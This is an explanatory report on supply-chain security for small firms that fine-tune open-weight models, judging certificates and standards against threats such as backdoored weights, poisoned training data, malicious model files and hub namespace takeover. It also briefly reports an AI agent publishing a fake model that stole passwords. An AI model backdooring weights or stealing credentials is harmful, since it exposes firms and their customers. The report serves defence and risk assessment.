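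Under the approval rule, a firm may check the supplier's track record or scan for malicious code, but the agency gives these as examples and doesn't require either. The agency also assumes that firms seeking this certificate generally don't train their own models, and directs those with higher risks to a more demanding certificate. "Input" in the data rule probably means what staff type or upload into an AI tool. If an assessor accepted that it also covered training data, poisoned data would move from "not covered" to "partly covered". The ratings for backdoored weights and safety drift would not change, because firms still wouldn't have to test a model before releasing it.

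### Uptake and cost

Certification bodies issued 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates in the year to March 2025, according to the NCSC, and the total was 19% higher than the year before. About 70% of the basic certificates, or some 26,000, went to micro and small organisations, but the Federation of Small Businesses puts uptake among small firms at only 3%.

Larger organisations are far more likely than smaller ones to follow Cyber Essentials. A government survey found that the share of larger businesses following the scheme rose from 23% to 30% in a year, and Computer Weekly reports a rise from 19% to 28% among charities in the same survey. The figures are self-reported, so they may include organisations that follow the controls without holding a certificate.

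Small firms may not get certified because few of their customers ask for a certificate. Some government contracts require one, but the NCSC notes that only 14% of businesses review the risks posed by their immediate suppliers, and a small customer such as a guesthouse owner choosing booking software is unlikely to do so.

The basic assessment has a fixed price, and a British firm with a turnover below £20 million can opt into free cyber insurance when it passes. Cyber Essentials Plus costs considerably more. Astarlogic, a start-up that went through Plus using Linux, reported spending around £3,000 and VAT on the audit, as well as the cost of three laptops. One company's bill is a rough guide at best, but a similar bill would be a noticeable expense for a firm of 12 people.

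### Does the certificate prevent attacks?

The main evidence for the scheme is the NCSC's statement that companies with the five controls are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than organisations without them. In the UK government's February 2026 press release, *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals*, ministers went further and presented the figure as "proving it works". Neither source gives the number of firms or claims behind the figure.

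The figure doesn't prove that the certificate caused the difference, because firms choose whether to apply. A firm that volunteers for a security assessment was probably more careful than average already. Suppose the certificate had no effect at all, and that 0.5% of careful firms and 5% of careless ones made a claim each year. If every certified firm was careful, and nine in ten uncertified firms were careless, the claim rate among uncertified firms would be

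0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.55%

Certified firms would then be 89% less likely to make a claim, even though the certificate had done nothing.

Those numbers are extreme, and careful firms are probably not ten times safer than careless ones. The controls also address weaknesses that criminals are known to exploit, so the certificate very likely prevents some claims. But the true effect could be much smaller than 92%.

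The free insurance also complicates the comparison. Some certified firms hold a policy only because it came with the certificate, and may never think of claiming on it. Uncertified firms have to buy their own cover, and those that expect trouble have more reason to buy it. A fairer study would compare similar firms with similar policies, or follow the same firms before and after certification.

St James's Place, a large British pensions and life insurance company, asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get the Cyber Essentials Plus certificate. Its director of cyber security reports about 80% fewer security incidents. Because the company asked its whole network, the result depends less on which firms would have volunteered. But the company had no comparison group, the firms may have made other improvements at the same time, and the figure appears in the NCSC's own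 promotional brochure.

None of this evidence concerns fine-tuning. Insurance claims and incident counts mostly reflect stolen passwords, fraud and ordinary malware, so they can't show whether a certified firm is less likely to load a bad model.

### What the scheme was designed to stop

Cyber Essentials was designed to counter people attacking from the internet with publicly known tools, so it would be unfair to judge it by whether it stops every attack. Chris Ensor, a deputy director of the NCSC, recounts that the scheme grew out of investigations into attacks on several large organisations. The investigators concluded that one or more of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. Outside experts proposed many more, but the designers kept the original five after asking whether each addition would make a tangible difference against the attackers they had in mind. They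 also recognised that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive for the organisations it was meant to help.

This is a good defence of leaving out backdoored weights, which take skill to make and have no publicly recorded victim. A firm of 12 is much more likely to lose a password, and it would have its priorities wrong if its one developer worked on backdoor scanners before switching on multi-factor login. IASME is also open about the scheme's limits, warning in its booklet that a certificate is no assurance that an organisation is free from vulnerabilities. The UK government is less careful on its *Cyber Essentials scheme* page, which claims that the scheme "helps protect against almost all cyber threats".

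This defence of the scheme is weaker for malicious model files. The criminals behind the October campaign uploaded ordinary malicious code to a public website and waited for anyone to download it. The NCSC designed the scheme to stop this kind of attack, which comes from the internet and uses publicly known tools.

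## Do larger certificates and AI security standards fill the gaps?

Larger certificates and AI security standards only partly fill the gaps. The certificates cover more than Cyber Essentials, but a firm can earn them without anyone testing its model or checking its training data for poisoning. A European standard published in December 2025 deals directly with most of the gaps, but it is voluntary, and there appears to be no recognised certificate for it yet.

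### Certificates for how a firm manages risk

ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known international standard for information security, lets a firm choose its own security measures, whereas Cyber Essentials sets a short fixed list. The firm decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, lists the risks to its information there, and chooses how to deal with them. It then compares its choices with a standard list of 93 controls and explains any it has left out. An auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and checks samples of records to see whether the firm does what it said it would. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

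Several of the 93 controls would help Pennywort. They cover backups, suppliers, the handling of passwords and other login secrets, and the separation of development systems from live ones. But the firm's own risk assessment largely determines how much it does about each, and none of the controls is specific to AI models.

Many firms score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by the damage it would do, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Pennywort might give backdoored weights a likelihood of 1, since no victim is publicly known, and a damage score of 4. If it has decided to act only on risk scores of 8 or more, it can accept this risk and do nothing. An auditor could challenge a careless score, but this one is defensible, and the standard lets the firm set the threshold.

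The firm also chooses the certificate's scope. Pennywort could certify the hosting and support of its booking platform and leave out model training. It would have to consider how the two are connected, and a good auditor would ask about a model that goes straight into the live product. A customer who sees only a logo on a website won't know what the certificate covers.

SOC 2, which is common among software companies that sell to American businesses, is an accountant's report, not a certificate. The firm describes its system and controls, and the accountant judges them against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Only the security criteria are compulsory, so Pennywort could leave out the criteria on "processing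 integrity". Those concern whether a system's processing is complete and accurate, and might lead an accountant to look at the assistant's refunds.

IASME designed its Cyber Assurance certificate as a more affordable alternative to ISO/IEC 27001 for small firms. Applicants need Cyber Essentials first. They then answer further questions about topics such as risk assessment, staff training, backups and data protection, and at the higher level an auditor checks the evidence. This would fix some of the ordinary weaknesses in Cyber Essentials, but it still certifies the organisation and not its model.

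ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, comes much closer to filling the gaps. It applies the method of ISO/IEC 27001 to how an organisation manages AI. Its controls cover the quality and origin of data, the testing of AI systems, and relations with suppliers. A firm that fine-tunes models could hardly justify leaving out the data controls unless it had excluded fine-tuning from the scope. The auditor would expect to see a record of where the 20,000 conversations came from and a test plan with results. But the auditor judges the firm's procedures and doesn't have to read the conversations or prompt the model, so 90 poisoned rows could go unnoticed in a carefully documented dataset.

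| | What the auditor checks | Who sets the scope | Can a firm pass if nobody outside it examines the model or data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether the firm follows a sound plan for its security risks | The firm | Yes |
| SOC 2 | Whether the firm's controls meet the criteria it chose | The firm | Yes |
| IASME Cyber Assurance | Answers to set questions, with evidence at the higher level | The firm, with the assessor's agreement | Yes |
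| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the firm follows a sound plan for managing AI | The firm | Yes, though the auditor should see records about both |

Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 is also fairly new. In September 2025, UKAS, the British body that checks whether certifiers are competent, was still assessing its first group for this standard. Seven certifiers were close to approval and 12 more had applied. UKAS had set up a committee to define "what good looks like" in these audits, so the early certificates may vary in rigour.

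Reliable prices are hard to find, because certifiers quote for each job and most published estimates come from companies that sell certificates or help firms prepare for them. Audit time is a better guide to cost. The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 27006, the rulebook for certifiers of ISO/IEC 27001, starts from six auditor days for an organisation of 11 to 15 people and adjusts for the complexity of its work. Preparing for the audit usually takes far longer, and at Pennywort most of that work would fall to the developer. CyberSmart's *AI Essentials* (2026) concludes that ISO/IEC 42001 demands more than many small users of AI need at first. That judgement is reasonable, although CyberSmart sells security services to small firms and would benefit from a simpler scheme.

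### The standard written for AI

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, is much more specific. It has 72 numbered provisions under 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal. Provisions that use "shall" are requirements, and those that use "should" are recommendations.

Most of the wording, though not the numbering, comes from the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in January 2025 to serve as the basis of an international standard. In the department's consultation, 80% of respondents supported the plan.

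ETSI's definition of a developer covers any business or individual "responsible for creating or adapting an AI model and/or system", and it explicitly includes open-source models. A firm that trains an adapter, as Pennywort does, is therefore a developer even if another company made the base model. Pennywort is also a system operator because it runs the model in its own product, and a data custodian because it controls the support log. The 12-person firm therefore has three of the standard's five roles, and the duties that go with them.

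ETSI says that some of the developer provisions are "less applicable" to systems with open-source models, and refers readers to a separate guide, TR 104 128. The provisions below are the most relevant to Pennywort.

| Provision | Who must act | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.2-3 | Developers | Tune models in a dedicated environment with restricted access, and keep non-public training data out of live systems |
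| 5.2.1-4.2 | Developers | Protect weights that could be confidential, in proportion to the risk |
| 5.2.3-2 | System operators | Justify in writing any use of models that are not well documented or secured |
| 5.2.3-3 | Developers and system operators | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers | Release hashes for model components they make available to others |
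| 5.2.4-2 | Developers | Record where public training data came from, how they got it and how the model uses it |

### What the provisions would change at Pennywort

The rule on separate environments would probably make the biggest difference. Pennywort trains and runs its assistant on the same rented server. Under the standard it would have to separate the two, and the 20,000 conversations could no longer sit on the machine that runs the guest chat. It would then be harder for a malicious model file opened during training to reach the live booking system, and a flaw in the chat software would not expose the support log. The rule goes further than Cyber Essentials, which allows both jobs on one machine.

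The separation isn't complete, because the adapter has to move to the live server and may carry memorised text. ETSI's provision 5.2.5-4 recommends checking whether a model's answers let users reconstruct its training data. A developer who asked her model about key safes before release would be following that advice.

The standard would require Pennywort to protect its weights in proportion to the risk, but it sets no minimum. That flexibility suits a document meant for both Pennywort and a laboratory with pathogen data, but it also means two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same private repository.

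The standard requires a justification for using a poorly documented model but doesn't define "well-documented". Most publishers of open-weight models withhold their training data, so on a strict reading almost every base model would need a justification. On a lenient reading, a long description on the model's page might be enough. ETSI gives the lack of another supplier as an example of a valid reason. The next provision, 5.2.3-2.1, is more useful because it requires a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk, whatever the justification. System operators must also share their justification with users, who might then learn something about the underlying model.

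Only system operators have the main duty to justify, even though the provision covers adapting a model, which is a developer's job. Pennywort is both operator and developer, so the distinction doesn't affect it. A contractor that tunes models for clients but never runs them would have to assess the risk, while the client would have to write the justification.

ETSI also doesn't specify which evaluations a firm should re-run. Pennywort could comply by repeating an accuracy test from the base model's page and getting the same score, but a backdoored model would pass that test too. If the developer tested the base model's refusals instead, she would have the baseline she needs to detect safety drift after fine-tuning. ETSI also requires a security test before release and recommends another after a major update. It recommends using independent testers with the right skills, but few firms of Pennywort's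 size could afford to hire them for every new adapter.

The standard warns that developers will probably discover poisoned public training data only after training, "if at all", so it requires records that make a later search possible. It recommends recording at least each source's web address and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that a dataset was poisoned between March and May, the developer can use the collection date to tell whether her copy is affected. However, the standard doesn't require her to keep the copy, and the original page may have changed by then.

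Those records are compulsory only for public data. For the firm's own support log, or text generated by another model, provision 5.2.4-1.1 only recommends documenting the sources. A separate provision requires checks on all data but sets no standard for them, so a developer could claim to comply after reading either 20 rows or 660.

None of the provisions mentions backdoors or adapters by name. A borrowed adapter would count as an external component, which requires its own risk assessment, and that assessment ought to consider backdoors in the weights. The standard also requires firms to give an AI system only the permissions it needs. This requirement would apply to the assistant's power to issue refunds, and would still help if every check on the weights had missed a backdoor.

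Some of the other duties look heavy for a small firm. Pennywort would have to publish a policy on how outsiders can report security flaws, maintain and test incident and recovery plans, and train its staff in AI security according to their roles. It could satisfy several of these duties with a page or two each, and the standard lets system operators take cost into account when they choose controls. But the standard has no shorter version for small firms, and the developer would have to work out for herself which of the 72 provisions matter most.

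### Who has to check the hash?

ETSI requires the developer of a model to release hashes so that others can verify its components, but it never directly requires them to check the hashes. The closest provision is 5.2.1-2, which requires firms to have processes and tools to "track, authenticate, manage version control and secure their assets". An assessor could reasonably read "authenticate" to include a hash check, but a firm could also argue that downloading from the right account was enough.

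The rule applies to Pennywort as a publisher only if the firm gives its model to someone else, such as a hotel chain that wants to run it in-house. As a recipient, the firm depends on the base model's developer following a voluntary standard.

The same difficulty affects security updates. Developers must provide them where possible and notify system operators, but the publisher of a free model generally doesn't know who they are. ETSI seems to have had a supplier and a known customer in mind. A firm that downloads weights anonymously takes on all the duties of a developer without any of the benefits of that relationship.

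### Can a firm get certified against it?

Organisations apparently cannot yet be assessed against ETSI's AI security standard under any recognised scheme. ETSI is preparing a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether an organisation meets the standard. WiredGov reported in January 2026 that the document was in development, and a minister said in a written answer on 10 June that the government was still working to produce it (UK Parliament, 2026). There appears to have been no announcement since that it is finished.

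Pennywort can already say it follows EN 304 223 and pay a consultant to check. But without an agreed method, the consultant has to decide what counts as proportionate protection or a sufficient evaluation, and a customer can't easily compare one consultant's verdict with another's. Even a finished method would need organisations willing to certify against it and someone to supervise them. Almost two years after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, its first certifiers were only nearing British approval.

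The standard's official status doesn't oblige any company to use it. National standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. The Estonian version, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry lists no related directive or regulation.

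### Government advice for the wrong readers

Much of the practical advice missing from the standard is in guidance on AI supply chains from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), published that October and updated in March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States co-published it. The guidance recommends using file formats that can't run code, checking models and data with hashes or digital signatures, testing outside data on an isolated system, and keeping a register of the exact model versions the organisation has approved. According to the guidance, the safer file formats rarely have significant downsides.

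The agencies admit that it is hard to verify how well many AI security tools work. They report that attackers are already poisoning AI training data and that several organisations have been victims, but they don't name any. Without details, a small firm can't tell whether the victims were similar to it.

The agencies are not cautious enough when they suggest that pruning (removing some weights), compressing or fine-tuning a downloaded model can disrupt malicious changes. Some backdoors survive fine-tuning and others stay dormant until the model is compressed, so a firm that compresses a downloaded model for safety could activate the behaviour it hoped to remove.

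The Australian agency labels this guidance for large organisations, infrastructure and government. Pennywort's developer might well skip it for the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence for small business*, written with New Zealand's cyber security agency and an Australian small business council. That guide covers only cloud AI services, such as ChatGPT and Copilot. Its nine-point checklist includes what staff may upload and who owns the data, but not downloading or fine-tuning a model.

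The guide does suit Pennywort's customers. It advises a business that wants a chatbot to check that the vendor is committed to security, for example through a recognised framework such as ISO 27001. If Pennywort had that certificate, it would reassure a guesthouse owner who followed this advice, even if the auditor had never asked about the model. The agencies give the certificate as one of several examples, but a busy owner is unlikely to ask for more.

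### The argument over a British AI certificate

In July 2026, the Federation of Small Businesses (FSB) called for a new "Responsible AI Essentials" certificate. Asian Trader's *FSB urges AI minister to help small firms adopt technology with confidence* reports that 92% of the small firms in the FSB's research had concerns about adopting AI, especially about data security, copyright and liability. About a third said better guidance on using AI would encourage them. According to CyberSmart, the FSB wants firms to assess themselves, with independent audits as well.

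A common certificate could save small firms from answering a different questionnaire for every large customer, and it would give customers something simple to ask for. The main worry is that firms would ignore it, as most have ignored Cyber Essentials. CyberSmart would therefore start with a free toolkit of practical steps and offer the certificate to firms that need to prove their security to a customer. It cites the FSB's finding that 29% of small businesses lack the know-how to put AI into practice, up from 17% in 2023. A toolkit will help more than a certificate if lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, but neither will change much for a firm like Pennywort if customers don't ask about AI security.

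The previous government had planned something similar, a self-assessment questionnaire called AI Management Essentials on how an organisation manages AI. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), updated on 6 February, reports that the department decided not to publish it. Most of the 65 responses to the consultation were favourable, but many respondents said that a single set of questions couldn't suit organisations of every size and role. Some found the language too technical, and others doubted that small firms could do what the questions implied. The department agreed that the tool was too broad and promised simpler guidance for small and medium-sized firms.

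The FSB's idea came five months later, under a different government, so this was not a rejection of it. HR Grapevine's *Burnham Government's AI reset must build trust among small firms, FSB says* (2026) notes that the FSB published its report days after the new prime minister gave the AI minister a seat in the Cabinet. The new government has since put money into the existing certificate, Cyber Essentials. In November it announced a 75% discount for small and medium-sized firms, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026).

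Neither plan would do much about tuned models as it stands. AI Management Essentials was meant to evaluate the processes around AI products, not the products themselves, and some respondents pointed out that firms using ready-made models often can't see how the supplier trained them. The promised replacement is for firms that deploy AI, so it may again leave out those that train it. The FSB's members worry mostly about services they buy, which is sensible because far more small firms use ChatGPT than train an adapter.

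CyberSmart's version of the certificate is the most developed. Its questions would depend on what a firm's AI can do, so a firm would answer few about a writing assistant and many about a system that changes business records. Pennywort's assistant would rightly get close attention because it can issue refunds. But the questions concern the information a system can reach, the actions it can take, and whether the firm can see and reverse them. They don't cover who supplied the weights or who could write to the training data, so the certificate would limit the damage from a bad model without making one less likely.

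### Should hubs and publishers do more?

All these schemes place the work on the firm at the end of the supply chain, which is often the least able to do it. Pennywort protects only itself and its customers by avoiding a malicious repository, while a hub that removes it protects everyone who would have downloaded it later.

The British code largely excludes model hubs. DSIT says that organisations that offer or sell models, but have no role in developing or deploying them, are "not likely to be in scope", and directs them to more general codes on software and company governance. Hugging Face also writes software and runs models for customers, so the exemption wouldn't cover everything it does. ETSI's standard omits DSIT's table of examples, but it doesn't define a role for hosts either. A hub might count as a data custodian for the datasets it stores, though the standard doesn't make this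 clear.

The definition of a developer, by contrast, includes individuals. A volunteer who compresses a popular model and uploads the result has probably adapted it, so under the code that person should have a policy for reporting flaws and an incident plan. Even in a voluntary code, it is hard to justify this when the company that hosts the file and millions of others may have no duties.

The events of 2026 suggest several duties that hubs could reasonably meet: scanning large files as well as small ones, comparing chat templates with the original developer's, warning logged-in users who downloaded a file the hub later removed, and sharing the hashes of malicious files with other hubs. Shared hashes would have exposed the copy that stayed on Ollama after Hugging Face's November takedown.

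Requiring hubs to guarantee that models are safe would be a mistake. No scanner can reliably find backdoors in weights. Even if a scanner wrongly flagged only 1% of the 3.27 million public models that Düzgün examined, the hub would have about 32,700 false alarms. It might then block volunteers, whose compressed versions are the only ones many people can run. The cost would also burden small hubs more than Hugging Face, and criminals could move to sites that ignored the rules.

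The case for duties on the original publishers is stronger, because they know how they made their models and there are far fewer of them. They could release a hash in minutes, but listing the sources of training data is more contentious, since publishers may fear copyright claims or want to keep their methods from rivals. The duties would also be hard to enforce, because many of the most popular open-weight models come from China, and a British regulator would have little power over a company that gives its model away and has no British office.

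CLH News' *Trust Gap Threatens £42bn AI Opportunity, FSB says* reports that the FSB wants the government to require standard "model cards" stating where a customer's data goes, whether the provider trains on it, who owns the output and who is liable for mistakes. This information is useful for a hosted service. For a model on its own server, Pennywort already knows where the data goes, and would learn more from a card that listed which models this one was derived from, everyone who had changed the weights, and the hash of each version.

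## What is the least a small firm should do?

A small firm should put eight controls in place, starting with securing the accounts and access tokens that protect its tuned weights. It should then check downloaded models, open them on an isolated machine, and run a test before each release. At a firm like Pennywort, setting up all eight controls would take one developer about a week. They would stop most of the attacks that criminals are known to have tried through model hubs. They can't rule out a backdoor in a base model, so the firm also needs to be able to withdraw a bad model quickly.

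### How the controls rank

With perfect information, a firm could score each control as

V = p · L · s / c

where p is the yearly chance of the threat, L is the loss it would cause, s is the share of that loss the control would prevent, and c is the control's cost. Nobody has reliable values of p and L for small firms, so the order in the table is a judgement. The times are rough estimates for Pennywort and add up to 40 hours.

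| Priority | Control | How often the threat appears | Likely damage | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store tuned weights privately, with multi-factor login and narrow, expiring tokens | Often; people regularly expose credentials | High; a thief may copy or replace the model | 2 hours |
| 2 | Take base models from the publisher's own account, fixed to one version and hash | Repeatedly in 2026 | High; an attacker may control the machine | 1 hour |
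| 3 | Refuse custom loading code, prefer safetensors and inspect the chat template | Repeatedly in 2026 | High, for the same reason | 1 hour |
| 4 | Load and train on an isolated machine | Occasionally, through software flaws and bad packages | High | 12 hours |
| 5 | Compare the base and tuned models before release | Probably often, since safety drift needs no attacker | Low for a simple chatbot, higher with tools | 16 hours |
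| 6 | Keep a known good version and a plan for withdrawing a bad one | Whenever something else fails | Varies | 4 hours |
| 7 | Record every data source and restrict who can change the data | Reported by governments, without named victims | Moderate | 4 hours |
| 8 | Avoid unknown adapters | No publicly known victim | Possibly high | None |

The first three controls take little effort and address problems that have already occurred. Isolation would limit more kinds of harm than either check on downloads, but it takes a day and a half to set up. Safety drift is probably the most common problem, but testing for it ranks fifth because weaker refusals do limited harm in an assistant that mostly answers questions about late check-ins.

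Some firms should change the order. A firm that trains mainly on strangers' datasets should record and protect its data before taking any step ranked below third. Avoiding unknown adapters ranks last because no victims are known, but most firms can do it today at no cost.

### Accounts and tokens

Pennywort's developer should turn on multi-factor login for every account that can reach the weights. These include her accounts with the hub and the server rental company, and the email account that can reset both passwords. She should also check that the repository is private and remove anyone who no longer needs access.

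The live server only needs to read one repository, so its token shouldn't allow uploads or give access to anything else. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* explains that logging in through a browser creates a token that expires but renews itself while in use. That suits the developer's laptop. A token she creates by hand for a server may last much longer, so she should give it an expiry date or set a calendar reminder to replace it. She could also avoid keeping a token on the live server by copying the adapter across herself at each release, since it is only 90 megabytes.

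These steps stop a thief who has only a password, and they limit what anyone can do with a stolen token. They don't stop a colleague with legitimate access from copying the weights, or guests from getting the assistant to reveal memorised details.

### The right model, fixed to one version

The developer should follow a link to the base model from its publisher's website rather than search for it on the hub. The description on a model's page may not reveal a fake, since the imitation of an OpenAI model that HiddenLayer found in May had copied the original's description almost word for word. The choice of hub also matters because, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), PyTorch Hub does no automated security scanning or integrity checks, whereas Hugging Face runs several scanners.

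Even the correct model name can lead to the wrong files. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name and upload a different model under it. If the organisation had first moved its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirected the old name to the new one, so users had no reason to update their code. The redirect stopped once someone else registered the old name.

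The researchers demonstrated this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that offered models from Hugging Face. On both, they gained access to the environment that ran the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names an attacker could claim. Google has since started scanning daily for models whose original owners have gone.

Specifying a version largely solves this problem. Hugging Face's *Cache-system reference* states that its software uses the version called "main" by default, and the publisher can change that version at any time. The developer can instead request a particular commit, a saved state of the repository with a unique identifier. If an attacker took over the name, her request should fail because the attacker's repository would have no commit with that identifier. A label such as "v1.1" is weaker because whoever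 controls the repository can move it to different files. She should also keep a private copy of the 16-gigabyte checkpoint so she doesn't have to download it again.

### What hashes and signatures prove

Checking a hash takes four steps:

1. The publisher runs each file through a hash function. A common one, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number.
2. The publisher posts that number, ideally somewhere other than the download page.
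3. The developer runs the same function on the file she received.
4. She compares the two numbers. The chance that an accidentally damaged file would produce the same number is about 1 in 2^256, or 1 in 10^77.

The firm should save the publisher's hash of the model file and have its training program check the file against it before every run, which would also reveal changes made on the firm's own server. If the publisher posted no hash, the firm can record one at the first download, but it will only show whether the file has changed since then.

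Model signing helps when an attacker controls the publisher's page and can replace the hash along with the file. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for it, which works as follows:

1. The publisher's program hashes every file in the model and puts the results in a list called a manifest.
2. The program signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have.
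3. The developer's program uses the matching public key to check that this publisher signed the manifest.
4. It then hashes the files she received and compares them with the manifest.

An attacker who changes a file can't produce a valid new signature without the private key. The manifest can cover configuration files as well as weights. Sigstore, a free system, lets publishers sign with an account identity instead of managing a long-lived key. The developer has to know which identity to expect, because anyone can validly sign a fake model under their own name. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's and Google's model hubs have adopted the signing format. If a publisher doesn't sign its models, the developer has to rely on hashes.

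Both methods prove only that a file is unchanged since the publisher hashed or signed it. If the publisher trained on poisoned data, or an intruder altered the weights before release, the hash will still match and the signature will still be valid. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, its edition of the Australian-led guidance, gives the same warning about changes made before publication.

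The original developer's signature doesn't cover a compressed copy made by a volunteer. The volunteer can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest volunteer's signature on a backdoored copy is just as valid as an honest volunteer's. The best check would be to repeat the compression and see whether it produces an identical file. None of 198 popular GGUF repositories recorded enough information to do this, partly because the format has no place for some of it.

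Better records could fix much of the problem. In a trial on four of these repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details about how the volunteers had made the files and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly. If Pennywort's developer needs a smaller model before such records are normal, she should compress the verified checkpoint herself and test the result.

Few developers seem to check where their models come from. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged and found 22.1% of them mentioned in public code. They analysed how 817 projects used such models, and none of the common coding patterns included a check on the model's origin. The method would have missed rare patterns and checks done by hand. Flagged models also aren't always malicious, and the one mentioned most often was a model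 that Hugging Face uses for testing. A check is much more likely to happen if the training program does it automatically and doesn't start when the hash is wrong.

### Loading code, file formats and templates

The developer should leave custom loading code disabled and choose another model if hers won't load without it. She would lose few options, because *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found custom code in only 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). New designs are more likely to need custom code, and the number of repositories containing it jumped in the month DeepSeek released its R1 model. A firm that wants the newest model may have to wait until the standard software supports it.

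A small firm should download only the safetensors weights and the configuration files the model needs. Hugging Face's download tool can list a repository's files beforehand and skip the unwanted ones. Older models are more of a problem because versions fine-tuned from them often keep the old format. Nguyen and colleagues traced 24 fine-tuned versions of one popular flagged model and found that only four had moved to safetensors.

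The developer should compare the chat template with the original publisher's version and read any differences. These checks would have stopped the malicious files that criminals uploaded in 2026, but they would not have protected against flaws in the loading software or a backdoor in the weights.

### An isolated machine for training

Pennywort should rent a separate server for each training run and delete it afterwards. The server should hold the base model, the software packages and the training data, but no credentials the run doesn't need. A malicious file that ran there would then have no access to the booking system's password or a token for the firm's repository.

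The developer should download everything, then block outgoing connections, and only then open the model. The block should cover the hub too, because the fake Llama model that an AI agent published in November sent the passwords it stole to a repository on Hugging Face.

Anyone who downloads a private or restricted model needs a token and must remove it before opening the files. Hugging Face notes that its logout command deletes stored tokens but not one supplied through the server's environment settings, which the user must clear separately.

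Isolation also helps against malicious software packages, which no check on the model would catch. In 2024, according to NCSC New Zealand, attackers compromised a published AI library, and users who installed it also got cryptocurrency-mining malware. On an isolated server, such a program could waste processor time but couldn't send anything out.

When training finishes, the developer copies out the adapter in safetensors format, along with the training records. The main remaining weakness is the live server, which also has to load the base model and can't be cut off from the internet. A malicious file that did nothing during training could still do harm there, so this server should also hold as few credentials as possible.

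### Testing and withdrawal

Before each release, the developer should ask the base model and the tuned model the same questions. Comparing their answers can reveal safety drift, but probably not a backdoor. The developer should store the questions and the base model's answers where nobody can change them unnoticed, since altering them would make the comparison unreliable.

To restore a known good version of the assistant exactly, Pennywort needs the old adapter and the matching base model, chat template, system prompt, software versions and settings. It should keep these together, somewhere the live server can't overwrite them.

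The withdrawal plan can fit on one page. It should name two people who can switch the assistant off, because the developer will sometimes be on holiday. The first step is to disable the tools, and the second is to return to the last good version. If the fault may lie in the base model, the older version probably has it too, so the support desk should take over the chat instead. The plan should also cover replacing tokens, telling guesthouses and keeping a copy of the bad version for investigation. A rehearsal will show how long withdrawal takes.

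### Training data and adapters

For each batch of training data, the developer should record where it came from, when she collected it and who has edited it. Support staff have to write replies, but only the developer and one colleague should be able to change the dataset once it has been exported. After the final review, she should hash the dataset and set the training program to run only if the hash matches.

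Keeping these records prevents tampering after the review and lets the firm remove a bad source later, but someone still has to read a sample of the rows. The records also cover only the firm's own work, not the data used to train the original model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.9 million models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% declared their training datasets.

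The firm should refuse adapters from unknown accounts, and merged checkpoints that may contain such adapters. This doesn't protect the firm's own adapter from tampering, so the firm should also secure its accounts and access tokens.

### What an assessor could ask to see

Official guidance gives assessors little help with checking these controls. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (Sotiropoulos) explicitly leaves out how to verify that a firm meets the British code. NCSC New Zealand suggests useful questions, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" A firm could answer that by merely describing its intentions, so an assessor should ask for records and demonstrations.

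| Control | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Accounts and tokens | A list of every person and program with access, and each token's permissions and expiry date |
| Model source | The publisher's account, commit identifier and hash, followed by a fresh hash of the file on the live server |
| Loading and format | The loading settings, a list of downloaded files and a dated comparison of chat templates |
| Isolated machine | The network rules, and a demonstration that the machine can't reach an outside website |
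| Comparison test | The pass mark, both models' results and the answers that differed |
| Withdrawal plan | The date of the last rehearsal and how long the switch took |
| Training data | The list of sources, and ten randomly chosen rows that the firm can trace to them |
| Adapters | A list of every adapter in use and who made it |

Most of this evidence comes from doing the work, so it needn't require separate paperwork. A guesthouse owner could reasonably ask which model version is running and how quickly Pennywort can switch it off, but won't want to inspect network rules.

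### How this might go at Pennywort

Suppose the developer sets aside a week. On Monday morning she deletes an old, unused access token with upload rights. By the end of the day she has downloaded the base model from its publisher, checked its hash and found nothing odd in its template. She spends most of Tuesday and Wednesday morning on the isolated server.

While listing her data sources, she notices that 1,500 rows came from a public dataset whose uploader she can't identify. She drops them and trains only on the support desk's conversations.

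She will release the tuned model only if its failure rate on harmful requests is at most 2 percentage points higher than the base model's. On 300 requests, the base model fails 6 (2%) and the tuned model fails 21 (7%), which is over her limit. She then tests an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. It fails 9 (3%) and answers guests' questions almost as well as the final model. It also passes on a set of questions she had held back, so she releases it.

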